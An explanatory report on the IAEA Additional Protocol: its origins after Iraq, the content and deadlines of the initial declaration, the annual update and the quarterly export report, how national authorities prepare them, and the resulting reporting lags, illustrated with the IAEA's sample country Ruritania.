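# Declarations under the IAEA Additional Protocol: the initial declaration, the annual update and the quarterly export report

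## What the Additional Protocol requires and when

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. It supplements an older safeguards agreement by widening what the state must declare about its nuclear activities and where inspectors may go. The state must send the IAEA a full initial declaration within 180 days of its protocol entering into force, an annual update by 15 May, and a quarterly report on its exports of certain nuclear equipment and material. Each state concludes its own protocol, but the wording follows a model text, INFCIRC/540, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved on 15 May 1997.

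### What inspectors checked before the protocol

Safeguards are the technical measures by which the IAEA verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Madden gives a similar definition in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*. Inspectors count and measure material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for 2025.

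Most of this work rests on comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every party other than the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) to conclude one. These agreements follow a model, INFCIRC/153, which the Board approved in April 1971. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) sets out the terms. The state accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" (uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or anywhere under its control. The IAEA has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of this material.

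The procedures could not verify everything that the word "all" covered. The fullest explanation is in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy. The negotiators of 1970 and 1971 thought that obtaining nuclear material was the main obstacle to making a bomb, so they built a system of accounts in which the state reports its stocks and movements of material and inspectors check the figures. This worked for declared material, and the history reports no significant diversion from it. But a correct declaration can still be incomplete, and the IAEA spent nearly all its effort on correctness, checking that everything declared was where the state said it was.

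Much of the Additional Protocol addresses several features of the older agreement that made it hard to check whether a state's declarations were complete.

- On routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but that tool came to look confrontational, something to use only with a compelling case in hand.
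- The full procedures began only once uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Mines and earlier stages of processing lay outside them, as did material that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards and waste on which it had ended them.
- States did not have to report work that involved no nuclear material until shortly before such material arrived. A country developing gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, normally spends a long time making and testing rotors before any uranium goes in.
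- Nobody had to report exports of nuclear equipment. The reasoning was that the importing state had already accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, so it would presumably use the equipment in a plant that inspectors visited.

Until 1992, the standard rule also let a state withhold a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. A government could therefore nearly finish, or even finish, a plant in secret and still comply with its agreement.

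### Iraq and the model text of 1997

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had missed, even though some of the work had taken place in buildings next to those it was inspecting. Iraq had broken its agreement by concealing nuclear material. It had also extensively used imported equipment, built specially for nuclear purposes, in its undeclared uranium conversion and centrifuge work.

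The imports showed that the old reasoning about exports was wrong, because a state that had accepted safeguards on everything had still used the equipment in secret. They also pointed to a source of information that the IAEA had not been using. Rosenthal and colleagues observe that an export report carries information from one state about the activities of another. A government with something to hide does not control what its supplier declares.

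On their account, the agreement itself was only partly to blame. Some of the failure came from timid practice, which the IAEA could correct under its existing powers. In 1992 the Board changed the rule on design information, and in 1995 it accepted environmental sampling (swabs, for example, which can pick up traces of undeclared nuclear work) wherever inspectors already had access. To get information about activities without nuclear material, and access beyond the declared facilities, the IAEA needed new legal authority, which states would have to grant.

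The IAEA's secretariat put a draft protocol to the Board in June 1996. The Board gave it to a committee open to every member state, known as Committee 24, which met from July 1996 to April 1997. That was quick for a text of this kind, probably because it followed five years of study, field trials and consultation. The result was a compromise between governments that wanted a stronger IAEA and governments that wanted to spare their industries cost and intrusion. The lists of what states must report reflect this compromise by leaving out "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

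### Who has one in force

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may conclude an Additional Protocol, but the NPT does not expressly require it to. If it does conclude one, it accepts all the measures in the model, as the Board asked. The nuclear-weapon states could choose among the measures. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

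According to the latest official count, in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements of any kind had protocols in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had comprehensive agreements; the other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India. In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the EU (2026) congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing their protocols into force that year. Those two bring the total to 146, assuming nothing else has changed since the official count.

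That number is a poor guide to how much information the IAEA receives. Many states have hardly any nuclear material, and in mid-2025 about 99 of those with comprehensive agreements also had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the detailed procedures of the basic agreement. Such a state's declaration under the Additional Protocol may be very short. Some states with larger nuclear ambitions, meanwhile, remain outside the protocol. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reported in November that a planned nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include the protocol, although the head of the IAEA said he was satisfied with the agreement's inspection provisions.

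### What Article 2 lists

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) sets out the reporting duties in two articles. Article 2 lists the information and Article 3 sets the timing. The order of the list in Article 2 does not indicate when each item is due, so the two articles need to be read together.

Article 2.a has ten headings, and the state "shall provide" what they call for. They cover:

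1. research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of steps from uranium mine to waste store) that involves no nuclear material and that the government funds, authorises or controls;
2. operational activities at places that customarily use nuclear material, where the IAEA has identified information it wants and the state has agreed to supply it;
3. every building on every nuclear site, with a map;
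4. the scale of operations at each location engaged in an activity on the Annex I list;
5. uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium;
6. larger quantities of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, including exports and imports for non-nuclear purposes;
7. nuclear material exempted from safeguards;
8. waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, after safeguards on it have ended;
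9. exports of the items in Annex II and, when the IAEA asks, confirmation of imports;
10. the state's plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Annex I lists manufacturing and construction activities, about half of them connected with uranium enrichment. One entry is the construction of hot cells, shielded chambers where operators handle highly radioactive material remotely.

Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear material especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. A state must report its exports of these items, which include reactor pressure vessels, the thick steel containers that hold reactor cores.

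Article 2.b sets a weaker obligation, under which the state "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide the information, because much of it belongs to private parties. It covers research on enrichment, reprocessing (the chemical recovery of plutonium and uranium from used fuel) and certain waste processing that a company or university carries out without government money or control. It also covers activities near a nuclear site that the IAEA suspects are connected with the site. Article 2.c requires the state to clarify or amplify anything it has already sent if the IAEA asks.

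Most of this information is descriptive, unlike the accounts that a comprehensive agreement requires. A state describes what a building is for or how large an operation is. Even where it must give quantities, as with mines and impure uranium, the model text does not require "detailed nuclear material accountancy". The protocol also bars the IAEA from verifying the information "mechanistically or systematically", although inspectors can make selective visits, called complementary access.

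### When Article 3 makes it due

Article 3 groups the headings by deadline. Three headings have parts with different deadlines. The first sets one deadline for holdings of impure uranium and thorium and another for exports and imports. The second treats the further processing of waste separately from changes in its location, and the third treats an exporter's report separately from an importer's confirmation.

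| When it is due | What the state provides | Listed in | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force | Initial declaration: fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, site buildings, Annex I activities, mines and concentration plants, holdings of impure uranium and thorium, exempted material, ten-year plans | 2.a(i), (iii), (iv), (v), (vi)(a), (vii), (x); 2.b(i) | 3.a |
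| By 15 May each year | Annual update of the initial declaration for the previous calendar year, or a statement that nothing has changed | Same as above | 3.b |
| By 15 May each year | Exports and imports of impure uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes during the previous calendar year, above set quantities | 2.a(vi)(b), (c) | 3.c |
| Within 60 days of the end of each quarter | Quarterly export report on Annex II items | 2.a(ix)(a) | 3.d |
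| 180 days before further processing | Plans to process the waste under heading 8 | 2.a(viii) | 3.e |
| By 15 May each year | Changes in the location of that waste during the previous calendar year | 2.a(viii) | 3.e |
| At times the state and the IAEA agree | Operational activities at facilities and other places that customarily use nuclear material | 2.a(ii) | 3.f |
| Within 60 days of the IAEA's request | Importer confirmation of an export that another state has reported | 2.a(ix)(b) | 3.g |

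Two duties have no fixed deadline. A state must answer a question about activities near a site "in a timely fashion", and the Protocol sets no time limit for clarifications under Article 2.c.

The waste rule is the only one in Article 3 that sets a deadline before the event it concerns. Safeguards on the material have already ended, but processing could recover plutonium or enriched uranium from it, and a report afterwards would come too late for inspectors to watch. "Further processing" is therefore defined narrowly, and excludes repackaging the waste or conditioning it for storage or disposal without separating the elements.

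For the most part, the rest of the table has states reporting things that stay put (buildings, laboratories, mines) yearly and things that move quarterly. The third row is an exception, because a state reports exports of impure uranium for non-nuclear use once a year. The IAEA's model text reserves the quarterly interval for the specialised equipment and material in Annex II.

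## Preparing the initial declaration

The initial declaration is prepared by the national authority, the government body that collects the country's information and sends it to the IAEA. In most countries this is a nuclear regulator or a ministry. Its main reference is the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which has notes on every heading of Article 2 and sample forms for an invented country, Ruritania. The guidelines are only advice, but with minor exceptions every state that declared before 2004 followed them. A later IAEA guide to practice (2016) collects examples of how states did the work. It does not name the states or count the cases, so the examples are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

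### Finding who holds the information

A regulator knows about the reactors and fuel plants it licenses, but it may well not know about a university laboratory doing research on the fuel cycle or a private company making components for nuclear plants. In *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA’s Additional Protocol*, Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), from US national laboratories that help other governments prepare declarations, rank finding such activities among the most daunting parts of the work. They report that many of those governments needed help with the process of identifying activities that might have to be declared, approaching the people involved, and managing and reviewing the answers.

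Kovacic and colleagues recommend searching public sources in five steps. The authority first lists the organisations that might be involved, including universities and hospitals. It then chooses sources, such as company websites, trade publications, local news and research journals, and writes search terms. Next, it decides who will search, how to judge credibility, and how often to check each source, which might be weekly for general news and yearly for scientific publications. Finally, it plans what to do about a discovery and where to keep the record. They also advise writing down which activities turned out not to be declarable, so that the authority can explain its decision later and need not repeat the analysis.

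Other bodies can shorten the search. Customs and export-control offices know which companies have shipped nuclear equipment, and nuclear operators know their own suppliers.

Even after a state finds a company, it may have no legal power to make the company report. A company that handles no nuclear material may hold no licence, so the regulator has no licence conditions to enforce. The IAEA therefore advises states to write the duty to report, and the duty to admit inspectors, into national law. One state with a medium-sized nuclear programme translated its protocol and published it in its official collection of treaties, which made it binding on organisations in the country. It identified the changes its nuclear law needed, counted its sites, and met operators together with the IAEA to settle what they should declare. Parliament ratified the protocol only after these steps. The process took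 a few years, even though the state already had strict nuclear laws and a powerful regulator.

The US laboratories, by contrast, run workshops in which officials search for activities, assess them and produce a draft declaration. Drafting seems to be the quick part of the preparation, but a state that waited for entry into force before starting on its legislation would probably miss the 180-day deadline.

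### Collecting reports from companies

The authority can get the information in three ways. It can write to every company and university itself. Other ministries can collect the information from the bodies they oversee, check it and pass it on. Or the ministries can explain the reporting duty and let companies report directly to the authority. The IAEA warns that, in this last case, it must be clear who checks that the reports are complete.

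In the United States, the Commerce Department requires private companies to report on standard forms. Separate forms cover activities such as research, manufacturing and mining, and each company fills in the ones that match its work. The United States signed its protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009, and Kovacic and colleagues describe extensive preparation and training by government agencies in between. The US protocol also has a clause, absent from the model text, that lets the government leave out information of national security significance.

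Other authorities use simpler forms. One emails a spreadsheet or word-processor template to each organisation, with different questions for a uranium mine and a university. The authority later returns the final version, which the organisation uses as the starting point for the next year.

Two pieces of software help with preparing the declaration. The AP Declaration Helper, which the US government developed with the IAEA, is an online yes-or-no questionnaire that helps users decide whether an activity is likely to be declarable. Protocol Reporter, which the IAEA gives to states for free, produces the declaration in the standard format. Its third version, released in 2016, has one mode for contributors, who describe their own sites and activities, and another for the authority, which reviews and assembles the entries. One state gave Protocol Reporter to its facilities, but some of their data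 would not merge, and staff had to enter it by hand.

### Research by the state and by private bodies

Two of the eight parts cover fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. For each project, the IAEA asks for a general description without technical detail. The description covers the title and project number, the state's connection with the project, the work and its aims, progress so far, the intended application and any foreign partners. One sample entry describes the design and testing of an oven for sintering fuel pellets (heating pressed powder until it becomes solid). It lists the engineering school doing the work, the government as the funder and 30 November 2001 as the date for completing the design.

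Deciding which research to declare causes more confusion than any other part, according to the IAEA's practice guide. The protocol excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", and many researchers consider their own work basic. The guidelines set out a two-part test. The research must have a direct application if it succeeds, and that application must relate, at least in part, to developing one of the fuel-cycle processes that the protocol lists. Measuring reaction rates for a new reprocessing method meets both conditions, but similar chemistry aimed at recovering a medical isotope fails the second. Computer simulations and research on reactor safety can count, but studies of the health effects of radiation do not. One authority tells researchers to report doubtful projects and then makes the decision itself, which seems wise, since few researchers will have read the protocol.

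The IAEA also suggests that states volunteer an account of past work, because traces of it may turn up in public sources or environmental samples. One state with a former weapons programme commissioned a university to write a history of the facilities involved and attached it to the initial declaration. In 2004, South Korea disclosed past experiments alongside its initial declaration.

Research counts as state research if the state is involved through any one of ownership, funding, administrative control or licensing. Ruritania lists a privately funded study of laser enrichment as state research because a government laboratory carried it out. The private part of the declaration covers fewer fields but requires the same level of detail. In the sample entry, a company, Central Laser Research, is developing lasers to separate uranium isotopes and plans to finish assessing their feasibility in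 2003.

For private research the state must make "every reasonable effort", and neither the protocol nor the guidelines set a minimum. The practice guide has a list of possible measures:

- regulations that require private bodies to report such research;
- questionnaires to universities and companies that the authority has found through publications and professional societies;
- a review of nuclear patent applications;
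- questions to research organisations about work they have passed to spin-off companies;
- a comparison of the replies with the organisations' own websites.

On a natural reading, the obligation requires a state to ask, and a state that did these things would have met it even if it missed a secretive company.

### Buildings, and where a site ends

For each building on a site, the IAEA asks for the size, the use and, if the use does not make them obvious, the main contents. One line is usually enough. For example, building RA-12 at Ruritania's nuclear research centre has one floor of 1,100 square metres and houses a cafeteria with a serving area and a store. The centre's declaration has 26 entries of this kind, including entries for a visitor centre and four security gates. An accompanying map shows the exact boundary, the scale and the direction of north. The practice guide adds that the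 authority should describe underground structures and anything inside the boundary that a satellite image would show, such as an open storage yard. The authority should also describe any tent that will stand for a year.

Deciding which buildings belong to the site can be much harder. The state draws the boundary, starting from the area it has already defined for the IAEA in the design information for a nuclear facility. It then adds nearby installations that provide or use essential services, such as hot cells and waste treatment. Workshops, training centres and cooling towers at the same place also belong to the site, whoever owns them. The site of a closed plant still counts as a site until the IAEA agrees that the state has decommissioned the plant.

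The choice of boundary affects access. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. A wide boundary exposes unrelated tenants to visits, while a narrow one could make a relevant building harder for inspectors to reach. The IAEA recommends explaining any boundary that looks odd, such as one that bends around a single building. Ruritania, for example, left three buildings outside the boundary of its research centre. They had once housed studies of low-grade uranium ore and were later bought by companies working in bioengineering and solid-state physics. A note attached to the declaration explains this history and adds that the new owners are willing to meet the IAEA.

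Sites are hard to define at universities and old research centres, where nuclear laboratories may share a campus with unrelated businesses. One authority began by declaring every building on such a campus, with a separate list for the garages, offices and other unrelated premises. By contrast, the site could be a single room at a hospital whose only nuclear material is the depleted-uranium shielding in a radiotherapy machine. The IAEA would prefer the state to request an exemption for this material, which would leave no site to declare.

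The state can also use the declaration to warn of "managed access", meaning limits on what inspectors see or do, to protect commercial secrets, safety or security. For example, it can note that ventilation must run for a day before anyone enters a storage building. The practice guide recommends agreeing on details that still let inspectors achieve their purpose.

### Annex I activities and the scale of operations

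The protocol requires "a description of the scale of operations" at each location engaged in an Annex I activity, but does not define scale. The IAEA accepts either the approximate capacity and the share of it in use, or the amount produced during the period. It also asks for a short description of the product, detailed enough to show how the work fits into the country's nuclear programme. The sample entry for a company called Rotating Machines lists a capacity of about 200 centrifuge rotor tubes and assembled centrifuges a year and production of 20.

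A company that could make rotor tubes but does not make them has nothing to declare, because only actual production counts. How the customer uses the product makes no difference. For example, Ruritania declares a plant that can make about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year, although all but about 10 tonnes of its output went to non-nuclear uses. Products made for export count as well.

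Surveys can easily gather more than the protocol requires. Building a hot cell is an Annex I activity, but under the guidelines a state need not declare the manufacture of shielded windows or remote manipulators for one. One authority described in the practice guide still identified makers of both when it searched for companies that might have to report.

### Mines, material and ten-year plans

The four remaining parts involve fewer judgements.

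**Mines and concentration plants.** The state gives the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of each mine and concentration plant, and the actual production of the country as a whole. Ruritania lists a mine able to produce 300 tonnes of uranium a year and a national output of 250 tonnes. The state has to give a single mine's production only if the IAEA asks for it. The declaration also covers uranium recovered as a by-product, which an authority could overlook because the producer may be a gold, copper or phosphate company. Ruritania's list includes a phosphate plant with an annual capacity of one tonne of uranium.

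**Source-material holdings.** The state gives the quantity, chemical composition and intended use of its impure uranium and thorium at every location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. It adds up smaller stocks of more than one tonne each and declares the total if it exceeds the same limits. One entry records 376 tonnes of uranium, as an oxide, at a company that will use it in ceramics.

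**Exempted material.** A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities of nuclear material, or material for non-nuclear uses, from safeguards. It must declare the quantity, use and location of everything exempted as a small quantity, such as 10 grams of plutonium at a Ruritanian laboratory that examines irradiated fuel. For material exempted for non-nuclear use, estimates are enough, and the state must declare only larger amounts that have not yet reached their final form, such as 12,500 kilograms of depleted uranium at a company making radiation shielding. The authority can begin with its own accounting records, since the state should have declared the material before it was exempted. The IAEA will ask the state to explain any differences from its own records.

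A state has to declare only those ten-year plans that the responsible authorities have approved, and a brief statement of what it intends, where and by when is enough. In the sample, Ruritania plans a second 900-megawatt reactor at an existing power station, with construction starting by the end of 2002. A safeguards regulator seldom writes such plans, so it has to get them from the energy ministry or its equivalent.

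### Checking, numbering and sending

The IAEA advises authorities to review the reports they receive before forwarding them. They should check that each report is complete and detailed enough, compare it with other information, and return mistakes to whoever made them. The state that spent a few years preparing also verified the information at each of its sites during the 180 days. If an authority learns of an error after submitting the declaration, it should send a correction at once rather than wait for the annual update.

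The IAEA's numbering system lets a reader follow one activity through several declarations. Each state numbers its declarations consecutively and numbers the entries within each declaration from 1, so entry 21 of declaration 3 is "3-21". Ruritania's entry 3-21 describes a building at the research centre. It cross-references entries 2-1, a study of laser enrichment, and 5-1, the manufacture of centrifuges, because both activities take place in that building.

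Every heading gets its own declaration, and every site gets one as well. A state normally sends seven declarations plus one for each site, so a state with five sites sends 12:

| Number | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | State research |
| 2–6 | Buildings, one declaration for each of the five sites |
| 7 | Annex I activities |
| 8 | Mines and concentration plants |
| 9 | Source-material holdings |
| 10 | Exempted material |
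| 11 | Ten-year plans |
| 12 | Private research |

A state with nothing to report still sends the same number of declarations. For example, a state without mines sends the declaration on mines marked "Nothing to Declare". Under paragraph 9 of the guidelines, if the first quarterly export report is due before the initial declaration, it may take number 1, and the number of each other declaration then increases by one. This happened to Ruritania, whose initial declaration has the numbers 2 to 10. The calendar in Attachment 1 describes that package as "8 declarations", but it contains nine because Ruritania has two sites.

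In 2004 a state could send its declarations on paper, on a diskette in the diplomatic pouch, or as an encrypted email attachment. Delivery was still mostly on paper when the IAEA announced its secure web portal, the State Declarations Portal, which opened in 2017. The IAEA reported that 127 states, the European Commission and the joint Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency had joined by the end of June 2025. The portal also takes other safeguards documents, so members do not necessarily use it for protocol declarations.

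### A calendar for a protocol in force on 1 September 2026

An initial declaration usually describes the country on a single day, its "as of" date. The state may choose any day from entry into force to the end of the 180 days. In paragraph 12 of its guidelines, the IAEA suggests using 31 December of the year of entry into force if that date falls within the 180 days. The first annual update of the eight parts is then due a year later than it would otherwise be.

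Suppose a state with five sites follows this advice and brings its protocol into force on 1 September 2026. If the IAEA makes no requests in the meantime and the state submits everything in order of deadline, its first declarations are as follows.

| Due | Declaration | Date or period covered | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2026 | First quarterly export report | 1–30 September 2026 | 1 |
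| 28 February 2027 | Initial declaration | As of 31 December 2026 | 2–13 |
| 1 March 2027 | Second quarterly export report | October–December 2026 | 14 |
| 15 May 2027 | Trade in impure uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes; changes in the location of waste | 1 September–31 December 2026 | 15–16 |
| 30 May 2027 to 29 February 2028 | Four more quarterly export reports | The four quarters of 2027 | 17–20 |
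| 15 May 2028 | First annual update of the initial declaration, with the yearly reports on trade and waste | 2027 | 21–33 |

For a protocol that enters into force on 1 September 2026, the initial declaration is due 180 days later, on 28 February 2027. Because 31 December is day 121, paragraph 12 applies, and the declaration describes the situation on that date. The state then has 59 days to complete it. The 31 December date also suits mine production figures, which the IAEA expects to cover a full calendar year. The first export report covers only September and is due on 29 November, 60 days after the quarter ends. Attachment 1 gives the same due date for the third quarter of 2001.

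Paragraph 12 does not postpone the yearly reports on trade and waste, which are still due on 15 May 2027. An authority could easily miss this date if it had noted only that its first annual update was due in 2028. In the combined package of 15 May 2028, the trade report shares a declaration with source-material holdings, so the package has 13 numbered declarations, the original 12 and one on waste. Parts that have not changed still take a number, with a "No Change" entry.

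Ruritania's calendar differs because its protocol entered into force on 30 April 2001. The 180 days ended on 27 October, so the state could not choose 31 December. It chose 1 October, and its first annual update was due on 15 May 2002. A state can choose 31 December only if its protocol enters into force on or after 4 July. If the state in the worked example had also chosen 1 October, its first update would have been due on 15 May 2027, eleven weeks after the deadline for the initial declaration, and would have covered three months.

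The guidelines conflict on which date to use for source-material holdings. The explanatory notes call for the stocks held on the day the protocol enters into force, here 1 September 2026, but the timing notes for the same heading allow any date within the 180 days. A state planning to use 31 December throughout should ask the IAEA which date it wants for those stocks, or record them on both dates.

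## Updating the declaration by 15 May

The annual update revises the eight parts of the initial declaration. It covers the previous calendar year, so the update due on 15 May 2026 covered 2025 and described the country as it stood on 31 December 2025. Under the IAEA's model protocol, a state with no changes must still report that there were none.

National authorities start the update in winter. One authority in the IAEA's practice guide requires organisations to send in their information by 31 January, which leaves three and a half months for checking and combining it. Another starts in February under a project coordinator, holds weekly meetings and sends staff to every facility to confirm the changes. The IAEA advises authorities to ask every organisation that contributed the year before about new activities and about partners who may also have something to declare.

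### Revising an entry

Under the IAEA's guidelines, a state that needs to change one figure in an entry rewrites the whole entry and gives the old entry's number in a reference column. Ruritania first declared its heavy-water plant as entry 5-2, with a capacity of about 200 tonnes a year, about half of it in use. In the first update, the plant is entry 16-1, which refers back to 5-2 and gives a capacity of about 300 tonnes a year, about 70% of it in use. A reader can follow the references backwards to see how the plant has grown.

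When an activity ends, the state declares it one last time. It reports the final status of a research project that stopped during the year, states that a factory has stopped making an Annex I product, and lists a permanently closed mine with a capacity of zero. After that, the state need not mention the activity again unless work restarts.

A state with nothing to revise under a heading uses one of two standard phrases. "No Change" means that the previous declaration still holds, and "Nothing to Declare" means that the state has nothing of that kind. Ruritania wrote "No Change" for its 13-building power station. If it had written "Nothing to Declare", the IAEA could have read this as a claim that the site no longer existed.

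### Entries that the update leaves out

If an update revises some entries under a heading and does not mention the others, the IAEA assumes that the others are still valid, so the state does not have to retype them. The table compares Ruritania's initial declaration with its first update, for the parts that changed.

| Part | Initial entries | Revised | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| State research | 5 | 3 | 2 |
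| Buildings at the research centre | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| Annex I activities | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Mines and concentration plants | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Source-material holdings | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Exempted material | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten-year plans | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 15 | 44 |

An unchecked entry looks the same as one that was checked and found correct. If a company ignores the authority's letter, or the authority forgets to send one, the old description stays in force, possibly for years. The IAEA could then plan a visit to a workshop that has moved, or keep counting a finished project as active because no one sent the final entry.

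The problem is worse for figures that describe a period. Ruritania's initial declaration lists a company that had made 20 centrifuges, but the first update does not mention the company. If the IAEA takes the rule literally, it must assume that the entry is still valid. The omission could mean that the company made another 20, that it made none, or that nobody asked. This problem does not arise for Ruritania's six holdings of source material, because Ruritania restated them all.

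A state can easily remove the doubt by attaching a list of the entries its authority confirmed that year. The IAEA welcomes explanatory notes with any declaration, but the guidelines do not require such a list.

An update can also correct omissions from the initial declaration. Ruritania's first update adds a complex of ten hot cells, on which construction began in July 2001. The complex should have been in the initial declaration, which described the country as of 1 October 2001. The omission may be a mistake in the sample forms, but real updates presumably also add activities that the first search missed.

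### Trade and waste movements

Two kinds of information arrive each May without having been in the initial declaration.

**Trade in source material for non-nuclear use.** This covers exports and imports of impure uranium and thorium for products such as paint and ceramics. States report trade for nuclear purposes separately, under their basic safeguards agreements. A state must report any single shipment above 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium, and smaller shipments that together exceed those amounts within the year. Ruritania sent 4.2, 3.2 and 4.9 tonnes of uranium to Smalitania. The total was 12.3 tonnes, so each shipment has its own entry, with the date, the chemical form and any country it passed through.

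To see whether it has reached the reporting threshold, an exporter adds up its small shipments to each country separately, while an importer adds up everything it receives. A state could export nine tonnes of uranium to each of five countries and report none of the 45 tonnes, but a state that imported nine tonnes from each of two suppliers would have to report both shipments. When the IAEA compares the two sides' reports, a reported import with no matching export report may therefore be innocent.

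**Changes in the location of waste.** For waste on which safeguards have ended, the state reports only changes in location. The initial declaration does not list this waste, on the presumption that the IAEA already knows where it is. If the IAEA does not know, it contacts the state separately. Ruritania's sample entry records the move of 15 cement blocks from the research centre to a national waste store. The blocks held pieces of used fuel cladding containing 35 grams of plutonium and 40 grams of highly enriched uranium.

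Both reports describe events rather than ongoing conditions, so last year's entries do not carry over. In a year with no shipments or moves, the natural entry is "Nothing to Declare".

### How old the information can be

The reporting lag is the time between an event and the state's deadline for reporting it. For the annual update, the lag depends on when in the year the event happens, because all events in a calendar year have the same deadline. Changes on 1 January 2025 and 31 December 2025 both had to be reported by 15 May 2026. The table also gives the delay for a state that sent its update early, on 1 March.

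| Date of the change | Days until 15 May 2026 | Days until 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 499 | 424 |
| 1 July 2025 | 318 | 243 |
| 31 December 2025 | 135 | 60 |

If changes are spread evenly over the year, the average lag is 317 days, or about ten and a half months. For the equipment in the quarterly export reports, the longest lag is about five months.

For most entries, such as a new cafeteria, it makes little difference whether the IAEA learns of the change after 135 days or after 499. But the same deadline applies when a company starts making centrifuge rotor tubes. A company that started in early January 2025 could make them for 16 months before the state had to tell the IAEA.

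The update can also miss source material that a company acquires and uses up within the year, because the figures describe the stock on 31 December. If a company received 50 tonnes of uranium oxide in February and had turned all of it into finished ceramics by November, the stock would not appear in the figures for either year-end. The trade report would record the material if it was imported, but a domestic purchase would not appear anywhere in the update.

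### What shortens the wait

A state may send corrections and additions at any time, and the full update at any time before the deadline. The IAEA asks for information as soon as it is available, partly because every state with a protocol has the same due date. Its guidelines mention the difficulty of "a sudden flood of data on 15 May".

Early submission is of limited help. A complete update has to be valid as of 31 December, so no state can finish it before January. A state could report a single addition to the IAEA within days of the event, but only if its national authority knew about it. An authority that surveys companies once a year will usually not learn of the event before the survey.

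The IAEA can also ask a state questions about its declaration or about places near a nuclear site. In the sample forms, the IAEA asked Ruritania about three such places on 25 March 2002, and Ruritania answered 34 days later, on 28 April. One was a machine-tool factory and another was a pair of warehouses for rail transport casks. This is much quicker than the annual cycle, but the IAEA must first know what to ask about.

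A state must give the IAEA 180 days' notice before further processing of waste, rather than wait for the May update. Ruritania planned to recover 180 grams of plutonium from a tank of liquid waste, starting on 30 November 2002. Notice was due by 3 June, and Ruritania gave it in its update of 2 May, 212 days before the planned start. If it had made the plan on 1 July and given notice that day, the work could not have started before 28 December. The notice gives the purpose and the expected start and end dates, and the state must tell the IAEA if the dates or the place change.

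### New nuclear facilities

The annual lag would be most serious for a new reactor or enrichment plant, but a state must notify the IAEA of these facilities separately, under its comprehensive safeguards agreement. The duty therefore applies whether or not the state has an Additional Protocol.

Every comprehensive agreement requires the state to give the IAEA design information about a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it. The exact timing is in the subsidiary arrangements, a technical document in which the state and the IAEA settle how to apply the agreement. States did not always meet even the old 180-day limit. According to a Board paper that Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, the information arrived between 30 and 180 days before the nuclear material.

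The IAEA's secretariat proposed a much earlier deadline in November 1991, a few months after the discoveries in Iraq. It wanted to make it harder for a state to get a plant ready to operate without the IAEA's knowledge. It also wanted to remove any doubt about whether the state intended to put the plant under safeguards, and to gain time to plan inspections.

Most objections from governments were practical. Germany, supported by Canada, Cuba and Egypt, argued that it would be hard to tell so early in a project which information was relevant. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies sometimes design the plant and would have to consent. India and Zaire thought that information from the earliest stages was too trivial to be worth the cost of collecting. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested a compromise in which states would provide the information in stages. The secretariat revised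 its proposal, and the Board approved it in February 1992.

The staged approach answers much of the German and Indian objection, because it asks for little at the start:

- As soon as the state decides to build a facility, or to authorise its construction, it provides preliminary information. This covers what the facility is, its purpose, its nominal capacity and its location.
- It sends more as the design develops.
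- At least 180 days before construction starts, it sends a completed questionnaire based on the preliminary construction plans.
- At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives, it sends another questionnaire, based on the plant as built.

The same duty applies to modifications of existing facilities. Inspectors can check the information on site during construction, while walls and pipes are still easy to see. The IAEA can also ask for changes that make the plant easier to inspect, which cost much less before the concrete is poured.

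The provision on timing is known as modified Code 3.1, after its place in the subsidiary arrangements. Its current wording requires preliminary information as soon as the decision to construct or to authorise construction is taken, whichever comes earlier. One state requires the operator to give the national authority its name, the type of reactor, the general location and a rough schedule within 60 days of the government's decision. Probably no more than that is known at that stage, although 60 days is a lenient interpretation of "as soon as".

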